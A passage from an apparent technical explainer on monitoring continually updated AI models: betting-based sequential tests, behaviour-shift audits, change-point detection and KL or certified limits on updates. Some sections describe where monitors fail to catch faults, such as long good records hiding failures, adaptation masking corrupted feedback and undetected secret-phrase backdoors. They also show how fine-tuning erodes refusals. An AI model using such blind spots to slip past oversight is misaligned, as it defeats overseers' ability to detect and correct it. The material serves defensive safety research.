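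The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but a monitor that never stops has no final number of tests. The developer could instead give each test a smaller share than the last, in proportion to 1/k² for test k, so that the shares add up to 5%. After a year of updates every five hours, a test could raise an alarm only on a result that had about a one in 100 million chance of occurring if nothing were wrong. Few faults would produce evidence that strong in one version's answers, so it is better to accumulate evidence across versions.

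### Testing by betting

Imagine a bettor who suspects that the model has broken an invariant and bets on its next answer, at odds that would be fair if the invariant only just held. Take the invariant that the model refuses at least 95% of malware requests. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each time the model complies, the wealth is four times what it was. Each time the model refuses, the wealth shrinks by a factor of 0.8/0.95, or about 0.842. If the model complies with exactly 5% of requests, the average multiplier is

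0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

so the bettor gains nothing on average. If the model complies less often, the bettor loses.

This wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never goes below zero and, if the invariant holds, averages no more than 1 however the bettor decides when to stop. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, and that this happens with probability p. The average final wealth is at least 20p. That average cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20, or 5%.

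Here is a run that ends in an alarm at 1/0.05 = 20:

| Requests | Model's answers | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Refused | 0.50 |
| 5 | Complied | 2.01 |
| 6–9 | Refused | 1.01 |
| 10 | Complied | 4.05 |
| 11–12 | Refused | 2.87 |
| 13 | Complied | 11.48 |
| 14–15 | Refused | 8.14 |
| 16 | Complied | 32.56 |

The developer can check the wealth after every request without raising the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm. The developer can also carry the wealth over when the model changes, because each bet stays fair or unfavourable as long as the version that answers meets the invariant. The 5% limit therefore covers the monitor's whole life, across all versions of the model.

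Watching more invariants delays detection relatively little. For 50 of them, the developer raises the threshold from 20 to 50 × 20 = 1,000, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. If the model starts complying with 20% of malware requests, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 21 requests and 1,000 after about 49.

The choice of bet matters more. The multipliers above suit a compliance rate of 20%. At 10%, which is still twice the permitted rate, the losses from refusals outweigh the occasional gains and the wealth usually shrinks towards zero. A more cautious bet, with multipliers of 2 and 0.947, would typically detect the 10% rate after about 145 requests. Since nobody knows the size of a fault in advance, the developer can let software adjust the bets as answers come in. The guarantee still holds if the software sets each bet before it receives the next answer. *Conformal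 Selective Acting* (2026) imposes the same condition on models trained by reinforcement learning, and warns that running a sequential test on their released outputs after the fact is invalid.

### A test for shifts in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a small neural network, φ, to choose the bets. Their test compares a current model with a reference model and needs only the ability to send prompts to both, so an outside auditor could run it. It works as follows:

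1. Set the wealth to 1.
2. Send the next prompt to both models.
3. Score both answers from 0 to 1 on the chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the reference model's score b and the current model's score b′.
4. Compute the betting score, S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate.
5. Multiply the wealth by S.
6. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and report a change. Otherwise, train φ on all the scores so far and go back to step 2.

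Suppose that φ has learned from earlier prompts that the current model is more toxic than the reference model, and that it assigns 0.1 to a polite answer and −0.2 to a toxic one. With ε = 0, a polite answer from the reference model and a toxic one from the current model multiply the wealth by 1.3. The reverse multiplies it by 0.7, and two polite answers leave it unchanged. If the models behave alike, the gains and losses are equally likely and S averages 1. The wealth cannot become negative because the outputs of φ stay between −½ and ½.

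A tolerance above zero allows for small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator of S averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, S still averages at most 1. The argument also holds when the current model changes between prompts, provided every version stays within ε of the reference, though the experiments compared only fixed pairs of models.

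The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They tested every checkpoint against its original with up to 2,000 prompts, using software that scores toxicity. With ε = 0 and α = 5%, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and results for the other two models were similar. Checkpoints that had changed more took fewer prompts to detect, often a few hundred, which is few enough to run between five-hour updates.

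When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the betting test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. When they repeatedly applied an older test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, to the same growing data, its rate reached 8.3% for two of the three models. But each rate comes from 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms, and the betting test's highest rate, 4.2%, is one. The mathematical proof is a much better reason to trust the false-alarm limit than these counts.

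Choosing ε is harder. For one audit, the researchers measured how much Llama 3's behavior shifted when they changed only its sampling settings, which gave ε = 0.0038. At this tolerance, the test flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. The most toxic of these, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less. With a larger ε, the test flagged fewer of the five. ε works like the tolerated loss in a release gate, so somebody has to decide how much extra toxicity is acceptable.

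The test checks for any change in the distribution of scores, so an update that made the model less toxic could also set it off. A developer who wants alarms only for declines needs one-sided bets, like those in the malware example. Richter and colleagues say that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers. The test also needs a way to score the behaviour, and they consider scoring deception an open problem.

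### Following a model that adapts at every step

Sending fixed prompts to the model does not reveal how often it makes mistakes on the inputs it actually receives. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, track this for image classifiers that change their weights after every batch of images. Let R₀(θ₀) be the error rate of the original model on its original kind of data, and Rₖ(θₖ) the error rate of version k on the images that arrive at step k. The monitor should raise an alarm if

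(1/t) × [R₁(θ₁) + R₂(θ₂) + … + Rₜ(θₜ)] > R₀(θ₀) + ε

This covers the whole sequence of models, so it doesn't matter that each version exists for only one batch.

The developer must estimate these error rates from samples. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable for a single look, but over hundreds of looks some of the intervals will probably miss the true value. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with a stated probability that all of them are correct. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to stop a benchmark as soon as the score is precise enough. Schirmer and colleagues raise an alarm when the lower end of the interval for the average error exceeds an upper limit on the original error by more than ε. They set the total chance of a false alarm at 20%, four times the usual 5%.

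In test-time adaptation, the images usually arrive without labels, so nobody knows which answers are wrong. The monitor therefore uses the model's uncertainty as a proxy. It flags an image if 1 minus the probability of the model's top answer exceeds a threshold, and then estimates a minimum error rate:

average error ≥ share of new images flagged − share of original images flagged although the answer was right

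Suppose the monitor flags 30% of new images, and on the original data it flagged 8% of all images even though the model had classified them correctly. The error rate on the new images should then be at least 22%. If the permitted rate is 20%, the monitor raises an alarm, ignoring sampling error.

The estimate depends on the assumption that false flags on the new images do not exceed false flags on the original images plus unflagged errors on the new images. In the example, suppose that 15% of the new images are falsely flagged and another 2% are unflagged errors. The assumption fails, since 15 is more than 8 + 2. The true error rate is 30 − 15 + 2 = 17%, and the alarm is false.

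Adaptation can itself disturb the proxy. One common method, TENT, trains the model to be more certain, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer images. Schirmer and colleagues reset the threshold after every update by running the new version on 1,000 labelled images from the original data. They tested the monitor with four adaptation methods on four streams of images:

| Images | Error rate | Monitor |
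|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, unchanged | Within the limit | No alarm |
| ImageNet photographs with heavy noise | Over the limit at once | Alarm in fewer than 25 batches |
| School portraits from 1970 on, after training on earlier ones | Over the limit | Alarm about as fast |
| Satellite images from later years | Rose, but within the limit | No alarm |

The monitor also detected a model that had collapsed during adaptation and was putting every image in the same class. This is encouraging because the monitor relied on that model's own uncertainty.

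The assumption held in nearly all of these tests, with small violations early in some streams. For two methods that adapt only the model's last layer, the monitor missed severe faults because uncertainty was too weak a signal, until the researchers replaced uncertainty with each image's distance from the typical member of its class. A developer can check the assumption only by collecting labels, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

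Uncertainty would be a poor proxy for refusals in a language model. A model's uncertainty can be low even while it explains how to write malware, so the developer would still need a judge.

### Missed faults and long good records

Ville's inequality limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a case that comes close to this. Its detectors, calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, looked for a switch partway through recorded sessions with a language model. The best of them raised an alarm after the switch only 6.7% of the time, hardly better than chance. Planting faults on purpose, as Soni did in the control logic, would reveal a monitor this weak.

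A running average can also hide a recent failure behind a long good record. Suppose versions of a model fail on 1% of requests, the alarm limit is 3%, and the failure rate jumps to 10%. If this happens after 34 good versions, the average passes the limit ten versions later, or in about two days. After 1,000 good versions, it takes 286 more versions, or about two months.

A monitor can average only over a window of recent versions. With a window of 34 versions, the average passes the limit after eight bad ones, no matter how many good versions came before. But a short window contains less data, so small faults are harder to detect. And if the developer runs a separate test on every new window, the repeated testing again raises the chance of a false alarm.

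Good records weaken a bet in the same way, because every refusal shrinks the wealth. After 100 refusals in a row, the bettor in the malware example has about 0.00000003 left and has to win back the lost wealth before an alarm is possible. Change-point methods avoid this by starting a new bet at every moment the fault might have begun. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine the bets. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up their wealth, and the CUSUM method takes the largest. In the malware example, CUSUM is equivalent to restoring the wealth to 1 before a new bet whenever it has fallen below 1.

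A bettor who keeps getting fresh money will eventually win by luck, so a false alarm is bound to come. The threshold 1/α now guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α answers. A threshold of 20 could therefore produce a false alarm every 20 answers on average, which is too often to be useful. If the developer raises the threshold to 100,000, the average wait at 500 malware requests per five-hour update would be at least about six weeks. The table gives the approximate number of requests before an alarm once the model starts complying 20% of the time.

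| Refusals in a row before the fault | One continuous bet, threshold 20 | Restarted bets (CUSUM), threshold 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 82 |
| 100 | 144 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 82 |

For a model that keeps learning for months, restarting is clearly the better choice. Schirmer and colleagues also suggest this weaker kind of guarantee where late detection is worse than a false alarm. However, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a minimum average wait before a false alarm still allows false alarms to cluster at the start. A detector that raised a false alarm at once half the time and otherwise waited 200,000 answers would have an average wait of 100,000. The paper therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time.

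Zhou and colleagues also let the bettor choose what kind of change to bet on as data arrive. In one version, a language model proposes concepts that might have shifted in the text, and the bettor compares each new output with a stored sample of normal ones. In their experiments, as few as 30 stored examples were enough to control false alarms. On three real datasets, including one from software that writes up clinical visits, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. For a model that is meant to keep learning, though, the sample of normal outputs soon becomes outdated, and useful updates would trigger alarms too. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when the deployed agents learn. This problem doesn't arise when the monitor tests an invariant,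 such as a 95% refusal rate, instead of comparing outputs with a stored sample.

### Did the model change, or the judge?

Most of the 2026 work on language models applies these tools to narrower problems than an endless series of weight updates. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, describes an e-process that monitors a single answer as the model writes it. Li's study is closer to what a developer needs, because it monitors a product over time using an AI judge that may also change.

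The method runs two sets of bets on the judge's scores. One tracks scores for the product's new answers, and the other tracks scores for a fixed set of old answers that people have already rated, which Li calls anchors. A change in the product can't affect the anchors' scores, so if those scores move, the judge must have changed. If both sets of bets raise an alarm within a chosen interval, the method attributes the alarms to a change in the judge.

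Li tested this on 1,200-item streams of rated assistant answers, with 60 runs for each condition. The e-process gave false alarms 3% of the time on the drift-free streams where the rolling z-test gave them 75% of the time. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the switch in 7% of runs with 50 anchors and a check at every twentieth item, and in every run with 200 anchors and a check at every fifth item. On a second dataset of summaries, the same change in settings raised detection from 7% to only 83%.

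Li also found that a single monitor for the whole product can miss a fault that affects one topic. At all three sampling rates tested, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a drop in quality limited to creative writing, while separate monitors for each topic did. Running several monitors requires a higher threshold, but as the malware example showed, that adds only a few dozen requests.

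### When the model learns from the monitor's data

The guarantees also depend on how the data are generated. In the malware example, they require the chance of compliance to be at most 5% on every request, whatever came before. If the requests come from long conversations, a model that has complied once may be much more likely to comply again in the same conversation. The bettor can then win several times in a row even though the overall rate is still 5%.

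In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much dependence between observations can increase a monitor's false alarms. They studied forecasting models for data such as electricity use and traffic, with an added component that learns from the latest forecast errors. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 outcomes that determine their errors. In a simulation with no change to detect, a betting monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms raised one in two or three of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when forecasts shared outcomes. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in the simplest version, where nothing was learning. For a language model, the equivalent precaution would be to take one answer from each conversation or to use independent test prompts.

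Learning can also hide a fault from the monitor. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into the data and ran a change-point detector on the errors of two models, one frozen and one adapting. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs for the frozen model and in none for the adapting one, which had quickly adjusted to the change. That is fine if the change is real, but if someone has corrupted the feedback, the model has learned the corruption and its errors look normal. A canary release has the same weakness when developers evaluate an update using the same ratings that they used to train it. They can reduce this risk by keeping the originally tested model running on a sample of requests.

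An alarm can also do damage if the response to it is automatic. In Han and colleagues' main experiment, the system responded by resetting part of the learning component and making it learn faster for a while. Forecast errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs with immediate feedback. Without the reset, this happened in one run. Xie's list of possible responses includes human review and switching off a single feature, which would do less harm than a full reset if the alarm were false.

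## Can updates be limited so that a test result stays valid?

A monitor can raise an alarm only after an update has changed the model. A developer could instead restrict the updates so that every later version stays close enough to the tested model θ₀ for the old result to apply. The developer could limit the distance between the weights, limit the KL divergence between the models' answers, or prove that every permitted version meets a stated requirement.

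### Limits on the weights

The simplest limit is a cap on how far the weights may move in total:

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ r

Checking it takes almost no work, because the developer only has to compare two files of numbers. But updates of equal length can have very different effects. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use an approximation for small updates that shows why. If a skill such as refusing harmful requests has sensitivity λᵢ to movement in direction i, and the update moves the weights a distance dᵢ in that direction, then

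loss of the skill ≈ ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

Suppose λ is 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Moving 0.01 in the first direction raises the loss by 0.05, and moving as far in the second raises it by a millionth of that. A cap on distance small enough to limit the loss in the first direction would also prevent nearly all movement in the second, where the model could learn safely.

There seem to be few sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. A random update to billions of weights would nearly always miss the sensitive directions. Real updates depend on the training data, though, and training on even harmless data has often reduced refusals.

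### Limits on the answers

KL divergence compares what the models would write. For a request x, it is

KL(new‖old) = average of ln( p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) )

over answers y drawn from the new model. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. To estimate it, the developer samples answers from the new model, has both models compute the probability of each one, and averages the differences between the logarithms. The old model has to stay available, but it only scores existing answers and doesn't write any.

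Developers already use KL divergence in training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the most popular way to stop a model changing too much during this kind of RL. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − β × KL(new‖reference)

A large enough gain in reward outweighs the divergence penalty, so the penalty does not cap divergence. To enforce a cap, the developer has to measure the divergence after training and reject any update that exceeds the limit.

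Suppose the tested model fails on 0.1% of the tested requests, and the developer accepts only updates with KL(new‖old) of at most 0.02 on those requests. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event can change:

|p_new − p_old| ≤ √(KL/2) = √0.01 = 0.1

The failure rate could therefore rise from 0.1% to 10.1%.

A tighter bound comes from sorting the answers into two groups, failures and successes. Grouping answers can't increase the divergence, so the new failure rate p must satisfy

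p ln(p/0.001) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.999) ≤ 0.02

The largest p that does so is about 1.24%. No tighter bound follows from these two numbers alone, because a model that made failures more common and changed nothing else would reach this one.

The tighter bound is still weak for rare failures. The table uses the same cap of 0.02 throughout.

| Failure rate when tested | Pinsker's bound | Two-outcome bound | Possible increase |
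|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 3.6% | 3.6 times |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.24% | 12 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.0% | 0.40% | 400 times |
| 1 in a million | 10.0% | 0.29% | 2,900 times |

To guarantee that the rate q of a rare failure at most doubles, the developer needs a cap of about 0.39q. For a failure that happens once in a million requests, the cap would be about 0.0000004, which allows hardly any learning.

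The developer doesn't know the old failure rate exactly. If the model refused all 500 malware requests in its release test, its true compliance rate could still be 0.6%, and a cap of 0.02 on those requests would then allow a rate of 2.7% after the update.

The cap must also apply to whole answers. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.02 per token becomes 10 over a 500-token answer. Under a limit that loose, a model could go from failing on 0.1% of requests to failing on all of them, which takes a divergence of only 6.9.

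The order of the two models in the KL divergence also matters. With a cap of 0.02 on KL(old‖new), the 0.1% failure rate could rise to 2.4%, and a failure that had never happened before could reach a rate of 2%. Lambert explains that KL(new‖old) is especially large when the new model favours answers to which the old one gave low probability, which would include a new kind of harm.

### Which requests, and which reference?

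Like any average over ordinary traffic, a KL cap can miss harm on rare requests. In the earlier example, where malware makes up one request in 10,000 and the refusal rate falls from 99% to 49%, the divergence on malware requests could be as low as 1.66. That would add only 0.00017 to the average over all traffic, less than 1% of the permitted 0.02. Even a model that complied with every malware request could stay far below the cap.

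The developer can instead apply the cap to malware requests separately. If compliance with those requests starts at 1%, a limit of 0.02 would keep it below 3.6%. But the divergence also counts changes that don't matter. Suppose the tested model opens 99% of its refusals with the same phrase, and an update switches to a different phrase half the time. This produces a divergence of about 1.61, nearly the same as losing half the refusals. A strict cap would block both updates. To distinguish them, the developer has to run the ordinary refusal test, which sorts the answers into refusals and other replies.

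The choice of reference model matters even more for a model that keeps changing. Lambert notes that the reference in training is usually a fixed earlier model but can be a previous RL checkpoint. If each update only has to stay within 0.02 of the previous version, a failure rate that starts at 0.1% could rise to 1.24% after one update, 4.0% after two, 8.5% after three and 50% after eight. Eight updates would take 40 hours on Composer's schedule.

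KL divergence is not a true distance, so the divergences of successive updates can't just be added to get the total. Two updates of 0.02 each can leave the model 0.11 away from the tested version. The developer therefore has to measure each new version directly against θ₀. This keeps the bound at 1.24% however many updates follow, but the model will eventually reach the divergence limit. The developer then has to run the full suite again and, if the latest version passes, make it the new reference.

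### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

These bounds describe the worst model that a cap would allow, and most updates probably do less damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets, even when it is measured only on the new task. That would be convenient, because a developer often can't list everything a model already does.

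They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. Some versions learned by supervised fine-tuning (imitating supplied answers), and others by RL, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They then measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by RL had forgotten much less.

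In these language-model experiments, a curve based on KL(old‖new) accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, called ParityMNIST, with a three-layer network. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. Here R² was 0.96, and they compared several other measures:

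| Measure of change (ParityMNIST) | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.93 |
| Total variation, the quantity in Pinsker's inequality | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Weight change, unweighted sum | 0.34 |

Some networks forgot a lot after small weight changes, and others forgot little after large ones. This is good evidence against relying on weight distance.

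Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own answers. RL makes some of the answers the model already gives more likely, whereas supplied answers can pull it towards ones it would almost never have written. Two further experiments support this. A version of RL that learned only from correct answers forgot roughly as little as one that also learned from mistakes. And when the researchers trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to keep KL divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with RL.

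The result is encouraging for Composer, which also learns from its own recent sessions. But none of the six benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The R² of 0.71 describes a pattern across many training runs, so a single update could still do far more damage than the curve predicts. Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship is untested at the scale of the leading models, and they didn't study RL on data from older versions of a model. A developer with stored checkpoints could fit its own curve, using refusals as the outcome, and run the long test suite early whenever the divergence is unusually large.

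### Certifying a region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to find a region of weight space where the developer doesn't need to test again. They call it a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region T that contains the tested weights θ₀ and in which

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures failure on request x with correct answer y (one minus accuracy in the experiments), and δ is the permitted average of φ. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model reached θ′, so it would hold even if someone had corrupted the training data. A region containing only θ₀ meets the definition but allows no learning, so the method looks for the largest region it can certify.

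Finding the largest region is intractable when it can have any shape, so the researchers use a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. They run every test example through the network using ranges instead of single numbers, a technique called interval bound propagation. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, it contributes between 1.8 and 2.2. Repeating this through all the layers produces a range for each final score.

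Suppose a hateful comment scores between 1.8 and 2.2 for "hateful" and between 0.9 and 1.5 for "acceptable". Every model in the box then classifies it correctly. If the "acceptable" score could reach 1.9, the method would count a failure, even if no single set of weights produces both extremes. The method may therefore overcount failures, but it doesn't miss any. Computing the certificate takes at most about four times as much work as running the examples normally.

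To find a large box, the software widens the limits and applies a growing penalty whenever the worst-case failure rate exceeds δ. The largest boxes were not the most useful, because late in the search the software mostly widened the limits for weights with little influence on the output, while the weights that the next task needed stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose between them when the model learns its next task.

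Training can then use any method, as long as the software afterwards projects the weights back into the box by clipping each one to its limits. If the upper limit for a weight is 1.1 and training moves it to 1.3, the software sets it to 1.1. To protect several earlier tasks, the software keeps the weights inside the overlap of those tasks' boxes. The overlap can only shrink as tasks accumulate, unless the developer recomputes it with stored examples from the old tasks.

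### How many examples a certificate needs

The definition concerns an average over all possible requests, but the developer has only N examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality. For a failure rate, the developer can certify the limit δ with confidence 1 − β if

worst-case failure rate on the examples ≤ δ − √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points. To certify a failure rate of at most 10%, the developer needs a worst-case rate of at most 6.1% on the examples.

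This correction requires a very large number of examples when failures are rare. Certifying a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 1.5 million examples without a single failure anywhere in the box. Because each example either passes for the whole box or doesn't, the developer could instead use the rule of three, which would need only about 3,000. Both calculations require independent examples from the distribution that the certificate is meant to cover, and the developer should use examples that played no part in choosing the box. Like a KL cap, the certificate doesn't cover other kinds of requests.

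### What the certificates have covered

| Task | Network | Weights inside the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, learned in five pairs (Split-MNIST) | Two convolutional layers and one dense layer | All | Accuracy competitive with uncertified methods |
| Photographs, learned in five pairs (Split-CIFAR10) | ResNet18, an image classifier | Final classifier only | Competitive accuracy, but in one of three set-ups the guaranteed minimum was below what uncertified methods achieved |
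| Hate speech, with five new datasets | Five language models that turn text into numbers | One linear layer | A useful guarantee on the original dataset, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new one |
| Sentiment of messages in several languages | Similar language models | One linear layer | A useful guarantee on English, with accuracy comparable to elastic weight consolidation |

The last two rows involve large language models, but their weights stayed fixed and only one added layer learned. That layer sorted texts into two or three categories, and none of these experiments certified a model that writes text.

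Larger networks are a problem because the ranges become looser with every layer, and in a deep network a small range in an early layer can grow until the ranges of the final scores overlap for almost every example. The software then has to keep the early layers nearly fixed, so most of the learning must happen in the last few. Computing time was a smaller obstacle, at least for the small network, where learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

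A certificate can also prevent useful learning. In the hardest digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with an ordinary box. Freezing the weights that mattered most for the first task raised it to 39% at best. It reached 73% when the researchers had examples of the second task in advance and could leave room for it. A developer might have such examples for a planned feature, but not for the unplanned tasks that will also arise when a model learns from live use.

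### Certified updates in reinforcement learning

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same method to agents that learn by RL. In Frozen Lake, one of its two small grid worlds, an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The developer supplies a rule that marks unsafe moves, and software lists every position where at least one move is unsafe. Everywhere in the certified box, the agent must choose a safe move in all of these positions. The certificate needs no correction for sample size because the list is complete.

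If a position has M safe moves, the certificate requires their probabilities to add up to more than M/(M + 1). With two safe moves, the total must exceed two-thirds, so at least one safe move has a probability above one-third and every unsafe move has a probability below one-third. An agent that always makes its most likely move will therefore make a safe one.

After each training step on a new task, SafeAdapt clips the weights back into the box. The table shows how safely the agents behaved on the old task afterward, averaged over ten runs.

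| | Ordinary training | Elastic weight consolidation | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: dangerous positions handled safely | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: attempts completed without an unsafe move | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: dangerous positions handled safely | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: attempts completed without an unsafe move | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A hard limit can be worth having because a strong reward on the new task can override the penalty that elastic weight consolidation uses instead. SafeAdapt matched the best results on both new tasks, with a modest loss when the researchers enlarged Frozen Lake to an 8×8 grid.

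The certificate covers the holes in the old layout but not those in the new one. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent stays useful. In Poisoned Apple, where the agent collects good apples and avoids bad ones, the agent remained safe on the old task, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

Anisimov and colleagues assume a finite list of situations, a known set of unsafe actions and an agent that always takes its most likely action. Assistants that write text normally meet none of these conditions. Nobody can list every request, and whether a word is harmful depends on the rest of the answer. Assistants also usually choose their words partly at random, so an unsafe answer with a 10% probability would still appear one time in ten.

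### When training bends towards danger

An update can start in a safe direction and still end up causing harm. A network with just two weights, a and b, is enough to show how. Both start at zero, and the model's safety depends only on b. Suppose that fine-tuning minimises

L = −a − cab

where c is a constant. At the start, the gradient pushes only on a, so the first step appears perfectly safe. But once a has moved, the second term begins to push on b as well. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about ct²/2. If safety has sensitivity λ to b, then

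loss of safety ≈ ½λb² ≈ λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions: safety depends strongly on a small number of directions, the first update barely moves the model along them, and the curvature of the training objective pushes later updates towards them. The loss of safety then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. This bound holds only early in training, after the effect of the curvature has outweighed the small initial push.

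The proof also assumes that the tested model already gives every answer exactly the probability its developer wants, though Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough. The proof treats training as a smooth path towards a fixed objective. Composer's objective is less stable, because each round brings new sessions and Cursor has sometimes changed the reward.

The experiments support parts of the theory. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They calculated an overlap score, which measures how far an update moved the weights in those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the datasets that made the models harmful from those that did less damage.

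One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that the researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. It raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5, but its overlap score was similar to those of the harmless datasets. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly correlate with harmfulness.

Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power law itself. That would require measuring safety repeatedly during training, and estimating the strength of the curvature took too much computation. Their claim that the loss of safety is inevitable applies only where their conditions hold. Two of Llama's LoRA runs ended with a harmfulness score of 1.10, slightly below the original 1.11.

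If the theory is right, it is a strong argument against approving an update on the grounds that its first step points in a safe direction. It is also a reason not to judge a long training run by an early test, because a loss too small to notice after one hour could be 256 times as large after four. The argument is weaker against methods that correct every step. In the two-weight example, removing the push on b from each update keeps b at zero. Springer and colleagues reply that the sensitive directions rotate as the model changes, so a fixed correction goes out of date. This is plausible, but their main theorem describes training without correction.

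The theory supports a KL cap if the developer measures the divergence on the right requests. Assuming an ideal starting model, the loss of a skill equals KL(old‖new) on the requests that exercise it, so a cap on harmful requests directly limits the loss of refusals, while a cap on coding requests does not. The guarantee of a locally invariant domain still holds under this theory, because the guarantee covers every point in the region, whatever path training takes.

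### Limiting weights and activations together

A limit on part of a network can also fail because the rest of the network changes. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, show this for a single layer, whose output is f(Wh), where W is its weights and h is its input from earlier layers. For small changes,

change in output ≈ slope of f × (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀)

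Even if the layer's weights stay fixed (ΔW = 0), its output changes when earlier layers change its input. If training instead keeps h fixed on a set of known harmful prompts, the weights can still change in ways that affect the output for other prompts. Peng and colleagues conclude that a developer must limit changes to both the weights and h.

The argument is sound for limits on some layers or some directions, but it doesn't show that limits on weights can never be enough. For a given prompt, h can change only if earlier weights change, so a tight enough limit on every weight would also restrict h. Locally invariant domains depend on this.

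Peng and colleagues propose adjusting each weight update so that it barely changes the layer's output on known harmful prompts. Their method also uses a sparse autoencoder to identify internal features linked to refusal, and penalizes changes to these features on harmful prompts during training. The table shows the share of malicious prompts that received an unsafe answer, averaged over three separate fine-tuning tasks.

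| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of five other defences | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 19.7% | 10.1% |

Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Using both limits worked better than using either alone. The protection weakened when the training data contained harmful examples. On one task with Llama-2, 10.5% of answers were unsafe when 5% of the data was harmful, and 30.8% were unsafe when half of it was.

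Peng and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, mostly with openly harmful prompts and not with more advanced attacks. Their method guarantees nothing about a particular update. With both limits in place, the Llama-2 model still unsafely answered about one malicious prompt in nine, and the developer could learn this only by rerunning the safety tests.

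## How can millions of per-user versions be tested?

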